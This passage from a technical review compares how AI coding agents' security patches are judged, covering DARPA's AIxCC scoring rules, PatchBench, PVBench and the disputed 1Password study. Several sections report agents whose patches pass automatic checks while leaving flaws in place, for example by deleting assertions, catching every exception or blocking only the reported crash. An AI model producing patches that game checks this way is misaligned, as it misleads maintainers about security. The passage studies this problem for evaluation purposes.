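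This comparison can catch the silent defect in the mruby patch. When the first argument is a real array, the vulnerable program doesn't crash, so the input counts as harmless. The reference version uses all 15 arguments, while the agent's version uses the wrong ones.

An agent working on a newly discovered flaw has no reference version to compare its patch with. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing it with the vulnerable program instead, but acknowledge that this cannot account for behaviour that a correct patch should change. In the mruby case, the agent's patch would wrongly pass because it misreads the arguments in the same way as the vulnerable program, and the official fix would wrongly fail because it changes that behaviour.

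The PHP patch passes the output comparison even when a reference version is available. It would fail Shen and colleagues' formal definition, which requires the same output as the reference version on every input that the reference version accepts, including range(9.9, '0'). But their procedure classifies that call as a PoV because it crashes the vulnerable program, and an error message is an acceptable response to a PoV. The developer's test covers this case by specifying the expected output of the crashing call. Yu and colleagues found that, of the patches that passed the PoV and the old tests, over 40% failed tests of this kind.

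### When the developers' fix is a poor standard

Developers' tests and reference patches both rely on the maintainers having fixed the flaw correctly. According to Yu and colleagues, developers typically create such a test by running the PoV on the fixed program and recording what happens. The test therefore depends on choices they made in the fix, including arbitrary ones. For example, a test for the XML library libxml2 passes only if the program produces a particular error message about a circular definition. A patch that rejected the same file with a different message would fail the test, though it would be just as secure.

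Two different patches can both be correct. In the Python interpreter, an error partway through filling a list made the clean-up code read entries that the program had never initialised. The developers' patch records how many entries the program has filled, so that the clean-up code stops there. An AI tool's patch sets every entry to empty at the start. This takes more work for a long list, but it is just as effective, and it passed the developers' test.

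Yu and colleagues classify a patch that fails the developer's test as having missed the root cause if it changes a different function from the official fix. This rule gives the right diagnosis for mruby, but it assumes that there is only one right place for a repair. Comparing intermediate values has a similar problem. Cadar and colleagues see an advantage in specifications that can refer to values in the middle of a computation, but Shen and colleagues warn that comparing such values automatically may reject good patches, because two programs can reach the same output in different ways. The comparison is safer when a developer has chosen which values should match.

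Passing a developer's test doesn't prove that a patch is correct either. Yu and colleagues compared passing patches against the official fixes and found that some allocated far too much memory to hide a faulty index, or deleted the assertion that had exposed the bug.

A scoring fault can also make a correct patch fail. Le and colleagues describe an agent that properly repaired a flaw in Fiber, a web framework, and extended an existing test to cover the repair. The maintainers had changed the same test in their own fix. When the evaluation software tried to insert the maintainers' version of the test, it conflicted with the agent's edits, and the software recorded a failure without running the maintainers' test. The researchers now restore the original test files before inserting the maintainers' version.

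The official fix may be wrong. The faulty changes to ls and expr came from the tools' own developers. Shen and colleagues inspected the fixes behind their benchmark by hand. They discarded some for not removing the root cause and stripped unrelated changes from many others.

Without that inspection, any attack that still worked against an incomplete official fix would drop out of the test set, and an agent's patch that failed to stop it would lose no marks.

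## A complete objective written down: the scoring rules of AIxCC

The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016 was an early attempt to give machines a complete security objective. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final in Las Vegas that August, and DARPA (2016) called it the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. Seven autonomous systems each defended a set of network services, attacked their rivals' copies, and could replace a flawed service with a repaired one. A service that does nothing is perfectly secure, so the organisers could not score security alone. According to Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, they multiplied three factors:

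score = availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1, and fell if a repaired service failed functional tests or used more time or memory than the original. The security score was 2 if no rival broke the service in that round, and 1 otherwise. The evaluation score ranged from 1 to 2, and rose with the share of rivals that the system successfully attacked.

This formula had side effects. Replacing a service took it offline for one round, which reduced its availability score to 0. Since rivals broke only 20 of the 82 services, a system that patched only after an attack would have scored higher than one that patched in advance. The organisers also penalised extra memory and time because they wanted targeted repairs instead of general hardening. But they had padded their very small programs with an unused PDF and a pointless calculation over it, so teams could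 remove the padding and use the freed memory and time for general hardening.

DARPA's second attempt was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source projects in C and Java. *SoK*, a retrospective study by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), describes the final. Systems from seven teams worked on 53 challenges for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The rules come from version 2 of DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025).

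### What counts as a vulnerability

The guide defines a vulnerability as a flaw that enables a crash through a harness, a small program that feeds input data to part of the project. A proof of vulnerability (PoV) consists of the input bytes, the name of the harness and the build settings, such as which sanitizer to use. A PoV counts only if the organisers can reliably reproduce the crash and the fault is in the project, not the harness.

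In a "full-scan" challenge, the flaw can be anywhere in the code. In a "delta-scan" challenge, the system receives a project and a proposed change to it, and the crash must be possible only after the change.

The security goal behind this rule is that no input arriving through a harness crashes the program, which is a safety property. Besides memory errors, the goal covers planted flaws such as command injection and access to files outside the intended folder. Neither crashes a program by itself, so a check must turn the forbidden action into a crash. Other planted flaws were infinite loops, which a time limit turns into failures, just as a deadline turns a liveness goal into a safety property.

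The export flaw in the document server would score nothing under this rule, because a harness that passes bytes to the PDF code does not use Bob's account or the permission table. The flaw would count only if somebody wrote the owner's policy into the harness, by having it log in as Bob, request document 17 and crash if it received the document.

Many inputs can trigger the same flaw. After the deadline, the organisers group all the PoVs, including their own, by flaw. A system scores only for the last PoV it submitted for each flaw, but duplicates carry no penalty. The organisers call PoVs for the same flaw "variants" and use them to test patches.

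### How the organisers test a patch

The organisers apply each patch separately to the original code, build the project and run its functional tests. These can include the organisers' own tests, which the competing systems never saw. After the deadline, the organisers run every known variant of the flaw, and the patch must stop them all.

In an example from the guide, one flaw has five variants, four from three different teams and one from the organisers. Another has a single PoV, so a patch that blocked only that input could pass. The rule therefore checks whether any submitted attack still works, as an approximation of whether any attacker can still use the flaw. But it gives rivals a reason to look for more attacks. Trail of Bits, which later came second, wrote in *AIxCC finals* before the results that its system would strategically submit PoVs that might break other teams' patches.

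Rivals earned no points for attacking a new flaw that a patch introduced, because a PoV had to crash the original program. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, by contrast, rivals could download each repaired service and attack it, although Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that another team had accidentally introduced.

The functional tests are a proxy for whether the patched program still does everything its owner intends. They return only pass or fail, and the score does not account for any slowdown a patch causes. DARPA considered recognising patches with little effect on performance, but only through awards outside the score.

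When a system submits several patches that fix overlapping sets of flaws, the organisers select a small set that covers every flaw the system fixed, preferring narrow patches to broad ones. They count the rest as errors. The number of flaws a selected patch fixes does not affect its score. Fixing five flaws with one repair to a shared function can therefore earn at most 6 points, while fixing them with five separate patches can earn 30, even though maintainers might well prefer the single repair.

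### Points, time and accuracy

Each PoV is worth 2 points, each patch 6, and each correct assessment of a bug report 1. These values shrink with time. The multiplier is

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × time allowed)

so a submission loses half its value by the deadline. According to Zhang and colleagues, systems had 12 hours for a full scan and 6 for a delta scan. The rule rewards a short period of exposure, but the clock stops at submission. A patch that a maintainer can check in five minutes earns no more than one that takes a week to review.

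The organisers supplied the 13 bug reports in SARIF, a standard format for code-analysis tools. Five of the reports were false, and a system had to label each one correct or incorrect. Three of the seven teams relied on PoVs for this task. Since a PoV can only confirm a report, these teams only answered "correct" and could not score on the false reports.

A bundle is a claim that a PoV, a patch and a report, or any two of them, concern the same flaw. Pairing a PoV with a patch earns half their combined value. Linking a report adds 1 point if the bundle contains only a PoV, 2 if it contains only a patch, and 3 if it contains both. A complete bundle submitted immediately is therefore worth 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7 points. If any pairing is wrong, the system loses the bundle's value, because a wrong link wastes a developer's time.

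Finally, an accuracy multiplier reduces the score for the whole challenge. If r is the share of accurate submissions among all those counted as accurate or inaccurate, then

challenge score = (1 − (1 − r)⁴) × (PoVs + patches + assessments + bundles)

At r = 0.9 the multiplier is 0.9999, at 0.5 it is 0.94, and at 0.25 it is 0.68. The multiplier represents the burden of false reports on maintainers, but it treats every error alike. A patch that fails to compile, which anyone would notice immediately, counts the same as one that compiles and leaves the flaw in place. A patch that fails the functional tests doesn't count as an error, since real developers routinely revise patches after such failures.

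### A careless system and a careful one

Suppose a full-scan challenge contains four flaws and no bug reports. A fast, careless system submits everything after a tenth of the allotted time, so τ = 0.95. It proves all four flaws and bundles a patch with each PoV, but two of these patches don't stop the crash. It also submits eight patches for suspected flaws without any PoV, and none of them fixes anything. A slow, accurate system submits everything after nine-tenths of the time, so τ = 0.55. It proves, patches and correctly bundles all four flaws.

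| | Fast and careless | Slow and accurate |
|---|---|---|
| PoVs | 4 × 2 × 0.95 = 7.6 | 4 × 2 × 0.55 = 4.4 |
| Patches | 2 × 6 × 0.95 = 11.4 | 4 × 6 × 0.55 = 13.2 |
| Bundles | 2 × 3.8 − 2 × 0.95 = 5.7 | 4 × 2.2 = 8.8 |
| Sum | 24.7 | 26.4 |
| Accurate submissions | 8 of 20 | 12 of 12 |
| Accuracy multiplier | 0.8704 | 1 |
| Score | 21.5 | 26.4 |

The slow system wins narrowly. If it had missed one flaw entirely, it would have scored 19.8 and lost to a rival that fixed two flaws and submitted ten worthless patches.

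The eight wrong guesses lowered the fast system's score by only 2.9 points. Without them, it would have had 8 accurate submissions out of 12 and a score of 24.4. If one of the guesses had fixed one of the two remaining flaws, the system would have scored 27.6 and beaten the slow system. In this example, guessing raises the score even if seven guesses in eight are wrong, but a maintainer would have to review all eight.

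### Rules that need a judge

The formula alone would reward some patches that no maintainer would want, so the guide also lists grounds for disqualification. One is the "Superman defense", an unrealistic patch that hides a problem. In DARPA's example, a program has a double free, meaning it releases the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every call that releases memory would stop the crash, but the program would then never release any memory and might eventually run out. A short test would probably not reveal this.

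The guide also forbids patches that help a program evade a sanitizer, for instance by moving the faulty code into a separate process. Another rule forbids exploiting the scoring algorithm without addressing vulnerabilities, and in it DARPA concedes that it cannot rule out loopholes. A machine can't check compliance with such a rule unless somebody first lists the loopholes.

Team Atlanta, the group of university and Samsung researchers that won the final, gives two examples of "patches" that suppress a PoV without fixing the flaw. The first is to recompile C code with memory tagging or pointer authentication, two protections built into ARM processors. The source code stays faulty, so the flaw would return on a machine without these protections. Teams could not do this in the final, because they could submit only changes to source code and the organisers ran every PoV on x86 processors.

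The second example, a practical danger, was a patch that wraps a Java program's entry point in a block that catches every exception. Java programs signal many errors by throwing exceptions, and an uncaught one can end the program. With the patch, the harness detects no crash, but the faulty code still runs up to the point of failure, and the program may continue with incomplete data.

Team Atlanta tried to exclude such patches through its instructions to its agents. *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* includes a prompt that told them not to edit harnesses or tests, remove a feature to avoid the problem, or catch overly broad exceptions. The team considered retesting each patch more reliable than these instructions, but the broad exception block would also pass a retest with the same PoV.

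Sources differ on how strictly people reviewed the patches in the final. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes Team Atlanta's patching system, says the organisers validated patches manually, so a patch had to be semantically correct as well as pass the tests. The scoring guide provides for further reviews of "quality and integrity" after the round. But Zhang and colleagues list evaluating semantic correctness among the directions the competition did not cover. Scoring in the final is therefore weak evidence that a patch was fully correct.

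### Results of the final

Sources differ on the number of planted flaws. Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave 70. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the competition's database, list 63 (40 in C and 23 in Java). DARPA later corrected its announcement to 63, so 63 is the better figure.

The corrected announcement, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). It describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

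The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, 6 in C and 12 in Java, and said the systems patched 11. According to Carney, all 11 patches were for Java, and the systems wrote three of them without a PoV. Zhang and colleagues count 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched. Four of the 25 are signed integer overflows, which may be harmless.

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, Trail of Bits 219.4 and the security company Theori 210.7. Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before the accuracy multiplier, which lowered its score by 16.3 points, so it finished third and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. According to Trail of Bits, Theori's system was allowed up to two speculative patches for each one confirmed by a PoV, while Team Atlanta had switched off its system's ability to patch without a PoV. Speculation also helped Theori, which Team Atlanta credits with three correct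 patches produced without PoVs.

The scores also depended on whether a system kept running, which no rule mentions. The systems of Trail of Bits and Theori showed no activity after the third and fourth of the competition's seven phases, respectively, and Team Atlanta gained most of its lead in the later phases. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest PoV score but only 14.2 points for patches, because of a bug in the software that submitted them. Such failures make the ranking a poor guide to which system writes the best patches, though an owner would care about them too.

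Many tasks did not require advanced methods. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer for up to six hours per target, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They concluded that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished among the top three.

### Patches that passed the checks and were wrong

To study patching separately from the competition, Zhang and colleagues gave the same 63 flaws to two comparatively simple agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and received a working PoV and the sanitizer's output for each flaw. Each agent ran three times on each flaw. An automatic test built the patched program, reran the PoV and ran the functional tests. Two people then spent two person-weeks reviewing the patches that passed.

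| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automatic checks | 53 | 57 |
| Judged semantically wrong | 20 (37.7%) | 26 (45.6%) |
| Judged correct | 33 | 31 |

Zhang and colleagues describe these as shares of patches, but the numbers appear to count flaws, because the 33 and 31 in the last row match the numbers of flaws for which each agent produced at least one valid patch in three runs. If so, the share of individual patches that were wrong could be higher, because a flaw with one good patch and two bad ones counts as a success. The finalists' systems may also have done better than these agents, since together those systems correctly fixed 16 flaws that neither agent fixed.

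Together, the errors broke all three conditions for a correct patch. Some patches left the flaw in place. For example, agents often capped the number of repetitions in an infinite loop instead of fixing the reason it never ended. Others changed what the program does. One patch to the image library libavif produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and one to an archive library turned relative links inside an archive into absolute ones, when it only needed to reject dangerous links. A patch to systemd, which manages services on Linux, introduced a memory leak by removing a call that releases memory.

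The finalists' accuracy figures from the competition can't be compared directly with these results, because under its rules a patch could count as inaccurate because it failed to compile or because a better patch from the same team had made it redundant. Shellphish reached 100% on 11 patches, Team Atlanta 83.8% on 37 and Theori 31.7% on 63. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of Theori's low figure to a burst of invalid submissions on one or two challenges. They also caution that Shellphish's perfect record may partly reflect which flaws it happened to patch. Its system did, however, fuzz each patched program for five minutes before submission, a check the official rules did not include.

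## How often accepted patches are wrong

Two people reviewed Claude Code's patches for the AIxCC flaws by hand. Of the patches that had passed the automatic checks, they judged about 38% to be wrong. That test used a model from early 2025 and 63 flaws that experts had planted. Later studies used newer models and flaws that arose by accident, and several applied both a standard check and a stricter one to the same patches.

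### Flaws moved into newer code

Shen and colleagues first tested agents on SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 known flaws in C and C++ programs. SEC-bench accepts a patch if the program builds and the original PoV no longer triggers the sanitizer. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks.

The researchers had two reasons to doubt this score. The first was where the agent put its patches. When a sanitizer stops a program, it prints the crash stack, which lists the function that failed and the chain of calls that led to it. Codex changed a function on that list in 81% of its patches. That is often the right place, but developers had fixed 92 of the flaws outside the stack, and 64% of the agent's patches for those flaws still changed a function on it. These patches passed because the check only tests whether the reported crash is gone. The guard that an agent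 added to mruby's virtual machine passed for the same reason.

The other reason was that the flaws and their official fixes were public, so a model might have seen the answers in training.

PatchBench, the benchmark they built in response, has 213 tasks from 32 projects. The flaws come from ARVO, a collection of real vulnerabilities that supplies a PoV and an official fix for each. The researchers kept only flaws whose official fix lies outside the crash stack. They also compared two sets of functions: F_c, those on the stack when the program crashes, and F_p, those on the stack when the PoV first reaches the code that the fix changes. A flaw qualified if

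|F_p ∩ F_c| / |F_p ∪ F_c| ≤ 1/2

For example, if each stack has four functions and they share two, the overlap is 2/6 and the flaw qualifies. When the overlap is low, the error tends to occur in one part of the code and the crash in another, so an agent can't find the cause just by reading the sanitizer report.

Next they moved each flaw into a newer version of its project by applying the official fix in reverse. They looked for the newest version where this worked, meaning that the program built, the PoV triggered the same sanitizer error, and the official fix still removed it. They used a binary search, testing the middle of the project's history and continuing in the newer half if the flaw worked there and in the older half if it did not.

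A model could still paste in the official fix from memory. To prevent this, the researchers rewrote the code around the flaw so that the official fix no longer fitted, without changing what the code does. They renamed variables, rewrote loops, swapped blocks and operands, and inserted distracting code. They also made a larger, randomly chosen change, such as moving a condition into its own function.

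Other benchmarks, including PatchEval (2025), also let agents work on whole projects and run the patched code. Shen and colleagues consider these benchmarks' checks too weak to establish that a patch is correct.

### Did the agents remember the official fix?

Comparing the text of patches is a poor way to estimate how often agents reproduce official fixes. For one flaw in OpenEXR, an image library, Codex added the same bounds check as the developers in the same place. But it also wrote a different error message, added a comment and changed the limit of a loop, so a simple text comparison would find many differences.

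The researchers' measure, DiffBLEU, compares the agent's changes Δ_c with the developers' changes Δ_r, and the relevant code around them, C_c, with its counterpart C_r:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 B(Δ_r, Δ_c) + 0.3 B_w(Δ_r, Δ_c) + 0.2 S(C_r, C_c) + 0.2 D(C_r, C_c)

Each term lies between 0 and 1. B measures how many short sequences of symbols in the agent's changes also occur in the developers' changes. It ignores comments and the wording of messages, and it distinguishes adding a line from removing it. B_w is the same measure with more weight on keywords such as "if" and "while". S compares the grammatical structure of the surrounding code, and D compares how values flow from one variable to another.

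A patch counts as memorised if its similarity to the official patch scores above 0.75. Identical changes earn only 0.6, so the surrounding code has to match fairly well too. The threshold was set using 100 patches labelled by three people, then tested on 100 others. The labellers judged every patch above the threshold substantially similar to the official one, and disagreed with the measure on 1.1% of those below it.

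On SEC-bench, models given only the vulnerable code and some local context scored above the threshold much less often than agents given access to the whole project.

| Model | Model alone | Inside an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

The average for agents is about 25%. Shen and colleagues suspect that the extra context helps a model recall a fix it has seen. But the result could also arise without recall. A missing bounds check often has one natural repair, and an agent that can read the whole project and test its work should find that repair more often than a model that sees a single function.

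On PatchBench, the figures for the same three agents fell to 0.0%, 1.4% and 0.9%. Codex solved 126 of the tasks and never matched the reference patch this closely, so a patch can be correct without closely resembling the reference. The drop makes memorisation on SEC-bench somewhat more likely, but it doesn't settle the question, because the researchers chose PatchBench's flaws for having causes that are hard to locate, and such flaws may allow a wider range of repairs.

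### Eleven agents on PatchBench

Each agent received the source code, the PoV, the sanitizer report, and commands to build the program and rerun the PoV. It could spend up to $5 per task and could not search the web. Team Atlanta's AIxCC system, Atlantis, could spend up to $20 because it runs four groups of agents at once.

A task counted as solved if the patch stopped all the PoVs that fuzzing had produced, matched the reference version's output on harmless inputs, caused no sanitizer errors on them, and passed the project's tests. The last column of this table, calculated from the other two, is the share of patches that stopped the original PoV but did not solve the task.

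| Agent | Stopped the original PoV | Solved | Accepted by the PoV but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 39% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% | 47% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 43% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 56% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% | 36% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 45.3% | 45% |

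OpenHands is an open-source agent that can run various models, and RoboDuck is Theori's AIxCC system. On average, a check that reruns one PoV would have accepted almost twice as many patches as it should have.

Such a check also ranks agents wrongly. OpenHands with GPT-5 comes fourth of the 11 when ranked only by stopped PoVs, but eighth by tasks solved. RoboDuck comes last on both counts, yet its accepted patches were wrong less often than any other agent's. According to Shen and colleagues, its framework lets the model end a run when its confidence is too low. That may explain the result, although RoboDuck may also have finished mainly the easier tasks. Someone who has to review every accepted patch might reasonably prefer an agent that sometimes ends a run without submitting one.

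Raising the spending limit to $25 increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, with no improvement beyond $15. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

Testing more PoVs lowered the average pass rate from 83.1% to about 66%, and the behaviour checks lowered it further to 45.3%. Of the behaviour checks, the output comparison had the largest effect. Without it, the average share of solved tasks would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. To see whether this comparison rejects good patches over trivial differences, the researchers inspected all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, and judged every one a failed repair.

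The stricter checks also let some bad patches through. The researchers reviewed patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% of Codex's (9 of its 126 solved tasks) and 6.8% of Atlantis's only partly fixed the cause. Counting those 9 as wrong raises Codex's share of bad accepted patches from 39% to 43%.

These error rates are probably higher than an owner would see in ordinary use, for two reasons. PatchBench excludes every flaw that the developers fixed on the crash stack, and those flaws are presumably easier to fix. The agents were also told to fix the root cause and preserve the program's function, but they were given only the build and the PoV as checks. On average, a fifth of patches failed the project's own tests. A product such as CodeMender runs those tests before submitting a patch, so it would catch many of these errors.

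Better models have made accepted patches more likely to be correct. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeated the evaluation on the 63 AIxCC flaws with newer agents. With the best configurations of early 2026, about 80% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were correct, up from about 62% in the 2025 test, though the share for the weakest was still about 60%. The model now seems to matter more than the specialised software around it. On PatchBench, RoboDuck and Trail of Bits' Buttercup did much worse than Codex, although all three ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

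### How the wrong patches go wrong

The most common mistake on PatchBench was to block the reported crash without fixing the underlying flaw. The agent adds a bounds check, a null check or an early return near the crash, but other inputs still reach the flaw by a different route. This mistake accounts for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original PoV but failed another check, and for about the same share of two other agents' failures. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before the program wrote past its end, but other inputs with the same malformed values overflowed different arrays. Such patches fail the first condition for correctness, that no attacker can still use the flaw.

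Other patches stop every known attack but fail the second condition, because the program no longer does what its owner intends. In assimp, which reads 3D models, a loop skipped a face of the model without advancing its counter, and this later caused an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, changing the code after the mistake instead of correcting the mistake itself. This removed the overflow, but the program then returned a different number of faces from the reference version.

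Some agents deleted the vulnerable code. This can be correct, as when a program releases the same memory twice and the agent removes the second release. But in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, Buttercup removed the entire block that extracts information about encrypted connections. Less often, an agent added a check so broad that it rejected valid input along with the attack.

Testing with additional proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) would expose a patch that only blocks the symptom, but detecting the other errors requires some record of what the program should do with harmless inputs.

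### Developers' tests as the stricter check

Yu and colleagues used the maintainers' tests as that record. Their benchmark, PVBench, contains 209 flaws from 20 C and C++ projects, including PHP, the Python interpreter and the browser component V8. The largest groups are null-pointer errors (52) and assertions that an attacker can make fail (40). The researchers ran three repair systems, PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-Agent, and initially accepted a patch if it stopped the PoV and passed the regression tests.

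This first check was stronger than PatchBench's single PoV, yet a similar share of the patches it accepted, over 40%, failed the developers' tests.

Some of the patches in that 40% may be correct. Some developers' tests compare final output, as the PHP test does, but others build checks into the test program or compare values in the middle of a run, and these can reject a correct patch. Yu and colleagues sort the failures into three groups: missing the root cause, departing from the program's specification, and not doing what the developers intended. The last group could include patches that are secure and useful but differ from the maintainers' choice.

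Of the patches that passed the developers' tests, over 70% were equivalent to the official fixes. Together, the two figures imply that roughly 42 of every 100 patches accepted at first were equivalent to the official fix. This is a lower bound on the number of correct patches, because a patch can differ from the official fix and still be correct.

### FLAWED: 26% or 86%

In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a much worse figure, and a public dispute followed. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious vulnerabilities that became public between March and May 2026, recently enough that the models had probably not seen the fixes. The six included the Linux flaw Copy Fail and others in Chrome and the mail server Exim. The researchers deliberately picked flaws whose official fixes involved several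 files, functions or code paths.

The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in three modes: a single attempt, repeated attempts guided by a validator, and free exploration. For each flaw, they wrote nine prompts that varied in how much information they gave the agent and whether that information was true. They ran each combination of mode and prompt 20 times, producing 540 patches per model and flaw, or 6,480 in total. They excluded 400 attempts in which the agent appeared to have looked up the official fix. Both models then graded each remaining patch, and the researchers averaged the two grades.

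1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the 6,080 patches:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of substance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were fragile, because they blocked the route to a dangerous operation without removing the operation. In Spring AI, for example, an attacker could run code by getting text into a component that evaluates expressions. Both models often escaped certain characters in the text, whereas a sound fix replaces the component with a restricted one.

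The security company Trail of Bits (2026) replied in September with a post called *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. The company pointed out that two of the prompts, accounting for 22% of the data, contained instructions to apply the wrong fix. In 36% of the data, which overlaps with the first group, the agent could not build or run code. After removing both groups and the runs in which the agent had looked up the official fix, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the supplied exploit.

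The 86% is the share of patches that defeat one known attack, while the 26% is the share that close every known route and leave the rest of the program's behaviour intact. In PatchBench, Codex scored 97.2% on the first measure and 59.2% on the second. Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking the exploit does not prove that the repair is complete.

The 26.0% clean rate that 1Password reports implies about 1,581 clean patches in the whole study. Even if all of them were among the 3,067 that Trail of Bits examined, at least about 1,053 of the 2,634 patches that blocked the exploit, or 40%, were not clean by the study's own grading.

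The misleading prompts also account for little of the low average clean rate of 26.0%. 1Password reports a clean rate of 15% for prompts with incorrect information. If these are the two prompts that Trail of Bits objects to, the rate for the rest is (26.0 − 0.22 × 15) / 0.78, or about 29%. The rate was 31% for prompts with information that the researchers had checked carefully. Testing agents with bad information is reasonable, since real reports can point to the wrong place, as the public description of the mruby flaw does. But the average then depends on how many bad prompts the researchers decided to write, so it can't represent patching in general.

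The choice of flaws matters more. Clean rates ranged from 3% to 60% across the six flaws, and Trail of Bits puts the standard error of their mean at about nine percentage points. Six other flaws of similar difficulty could easily have produced a mean of 15% or 40%, and ordinary flaws might have produced a higher one.

The grading is another weakness. When models graded their own patches, they agreed with human reviewers on the exact outcome in only 65.9% of the cases that people checked, although they agreed on whether the original flaw was gone in 87.7%. The two models disagreed with each other on 36.8% of patches. Some mistakes made the agents look worse, as with the message broker ActiveMQ, where 8% of verdicts counted an intended change in behaviour as a regression. The official Linux fix contained an off-by-one error, which the automatic grader detected in only 24 of the 248 patches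 that repeated it, making the agents look better.

The instructions also didn't match the grading. Agents that had an exploit were told to stop once their patch defeated it, but the graders then looked for vulnerable paths that the exploit did not use, so an agent could follow its instructions exactly and still fail. The study therefore partly measured how well its own instructions stated the goal, although the incomplete patches were still unsafe.

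Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Trail of Bits and OpenAI run Patch the Planet, a project to repair open-source software, and the FLAWED paper criticised patches from that project. Hussain (2026), who used to work at Trail of Bits, adds in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the paper contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier benchmarks. 1Password has since revised its account of the study and now mentions feedback that the study's constraints may have limited what the agents could do.

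### Developers make mistakes too

One of the disputed patches was for freenginx, a web server that can run Perl code. Perl could destroy a callback, a piece of code stored for later, before freenginx had used it. The agent's patch kept the callback in memory but missed one of the vulnerable paths and introduced a new crash. If a request timed out, freenginx made the request unusable before releasing the callback. Releasing it could run Perl code that still tried to use the request. Rerunning the original exploit would not reveal this crash, because it happens during a later clean-up.

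The maintainer rejected the patch and wrote another, which covered all three vulnerable paths but introduced the same crash. Trail of Bits accepts the criticism of its patch but argues that an agent's error rate means little without a human error rate for comparison.

In the company's consulting work, clients fix the flaws it reports and its engineers check the fixes. The first fix did not fully resolve the problem for 283 of 2,265 vulnerabilities, or 12.5% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 14.5%). These developers knew their own software, had detailed reports and expected a review. The figure may be too low, because clients sometimes corrected a mistake after an informal conversation, before the formal review. The check also covered only whether the reported flaw was gone, so the figure might not include fixes that broke something else.

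In Patch the Planet, engineers directed the agents' work and checked their patches. By mid-September, maintainers had merged 126 of the 186 submissions they had decided on. Of the 126, they accepted the security fix as first proposed in 91 and revised it in 33; the records for the other two were unclear. Of the 60 submissions they closed, they explicitly rejected only four on technical grounds, and most of the rest had been superseded by other work. When Trail of Bits later searched for problems that its patches had caused, it found at least 15 bugs, none of them an exploitable vulnerability. Maintainers' approval is therefore better evidence that a patch is correct than a passing PoV, but maintainers still miss errors.

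### Which figures can be compared

| Study | Check | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Original PoV | 83.1% of tasks |
| Shen and colleagues | Many PoVs, behaviour on harmless inputs, project's tests | 45.3% of tasks |
| Yu and colleagues | Developer's test | Under 60% of patches that had passed the PoV and old tests |
| Team Atlanta, best agents of early 2026 | Semantic correctness | About 80% of patches that had passed the automatic checks |
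| Trail of Bits, on part of 1Password's data | Supplied exploit | 86% of 3,067 patches |
| 1Password | Grading by two models | 26.0% of 6,080 patches |
| Trail of Bits, on developers' first fixes | Review by engineers | 87.5% of 2,265 fixes |

The first two rows are the safest to compare because they cover the same agents and tasks under two different checks. The percentages in the third and fourth rows are shares of patches that had already passed a check, so they are not directly comparable with PatchBench's 45.3%, which is a share of all tasks. As a share of patches that had passed a check, PatchBench's figure would be about 55%. The last row should not be compared with any of the others, because the developers worked on different flaws under different conditions.

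With that adjustment, about 45% of accepted patches failed a stricter standard in PatchBench, over 40% in Yu and colleagues' study, and at least 40% in the part of 1Password's data that Trail of Bits examined. For the best agents on the AIxCC flaws, the share was about 20%. The first three figures are close partly by chance, since they come from different models, flaws and standards. Two of them also come from flaws that researchers selected because they were hard to repair.

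None of these studies used a random sample of the flaws that maintainers deal with, so their results don't establish the error rate for everyday repairs. PatchBench and PVBench contain only C and C++ flaws that make a program crash, trip a sanitizer or fail an assertion, so they don't measure the error rate for missing permission checks like the one on the document server's export path.

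## When agents pass the check without meeting the goal

A pass can be wrong, or worthless as evidence, for at least three reasons. One is an honest mistake that the check does not catch. Suppose an agent adds a permission lookup to the document server's export path but overlooks a separate function that exports whole folders. Bob's PoV stops working and the old tests still pass, because no test exports a folder.

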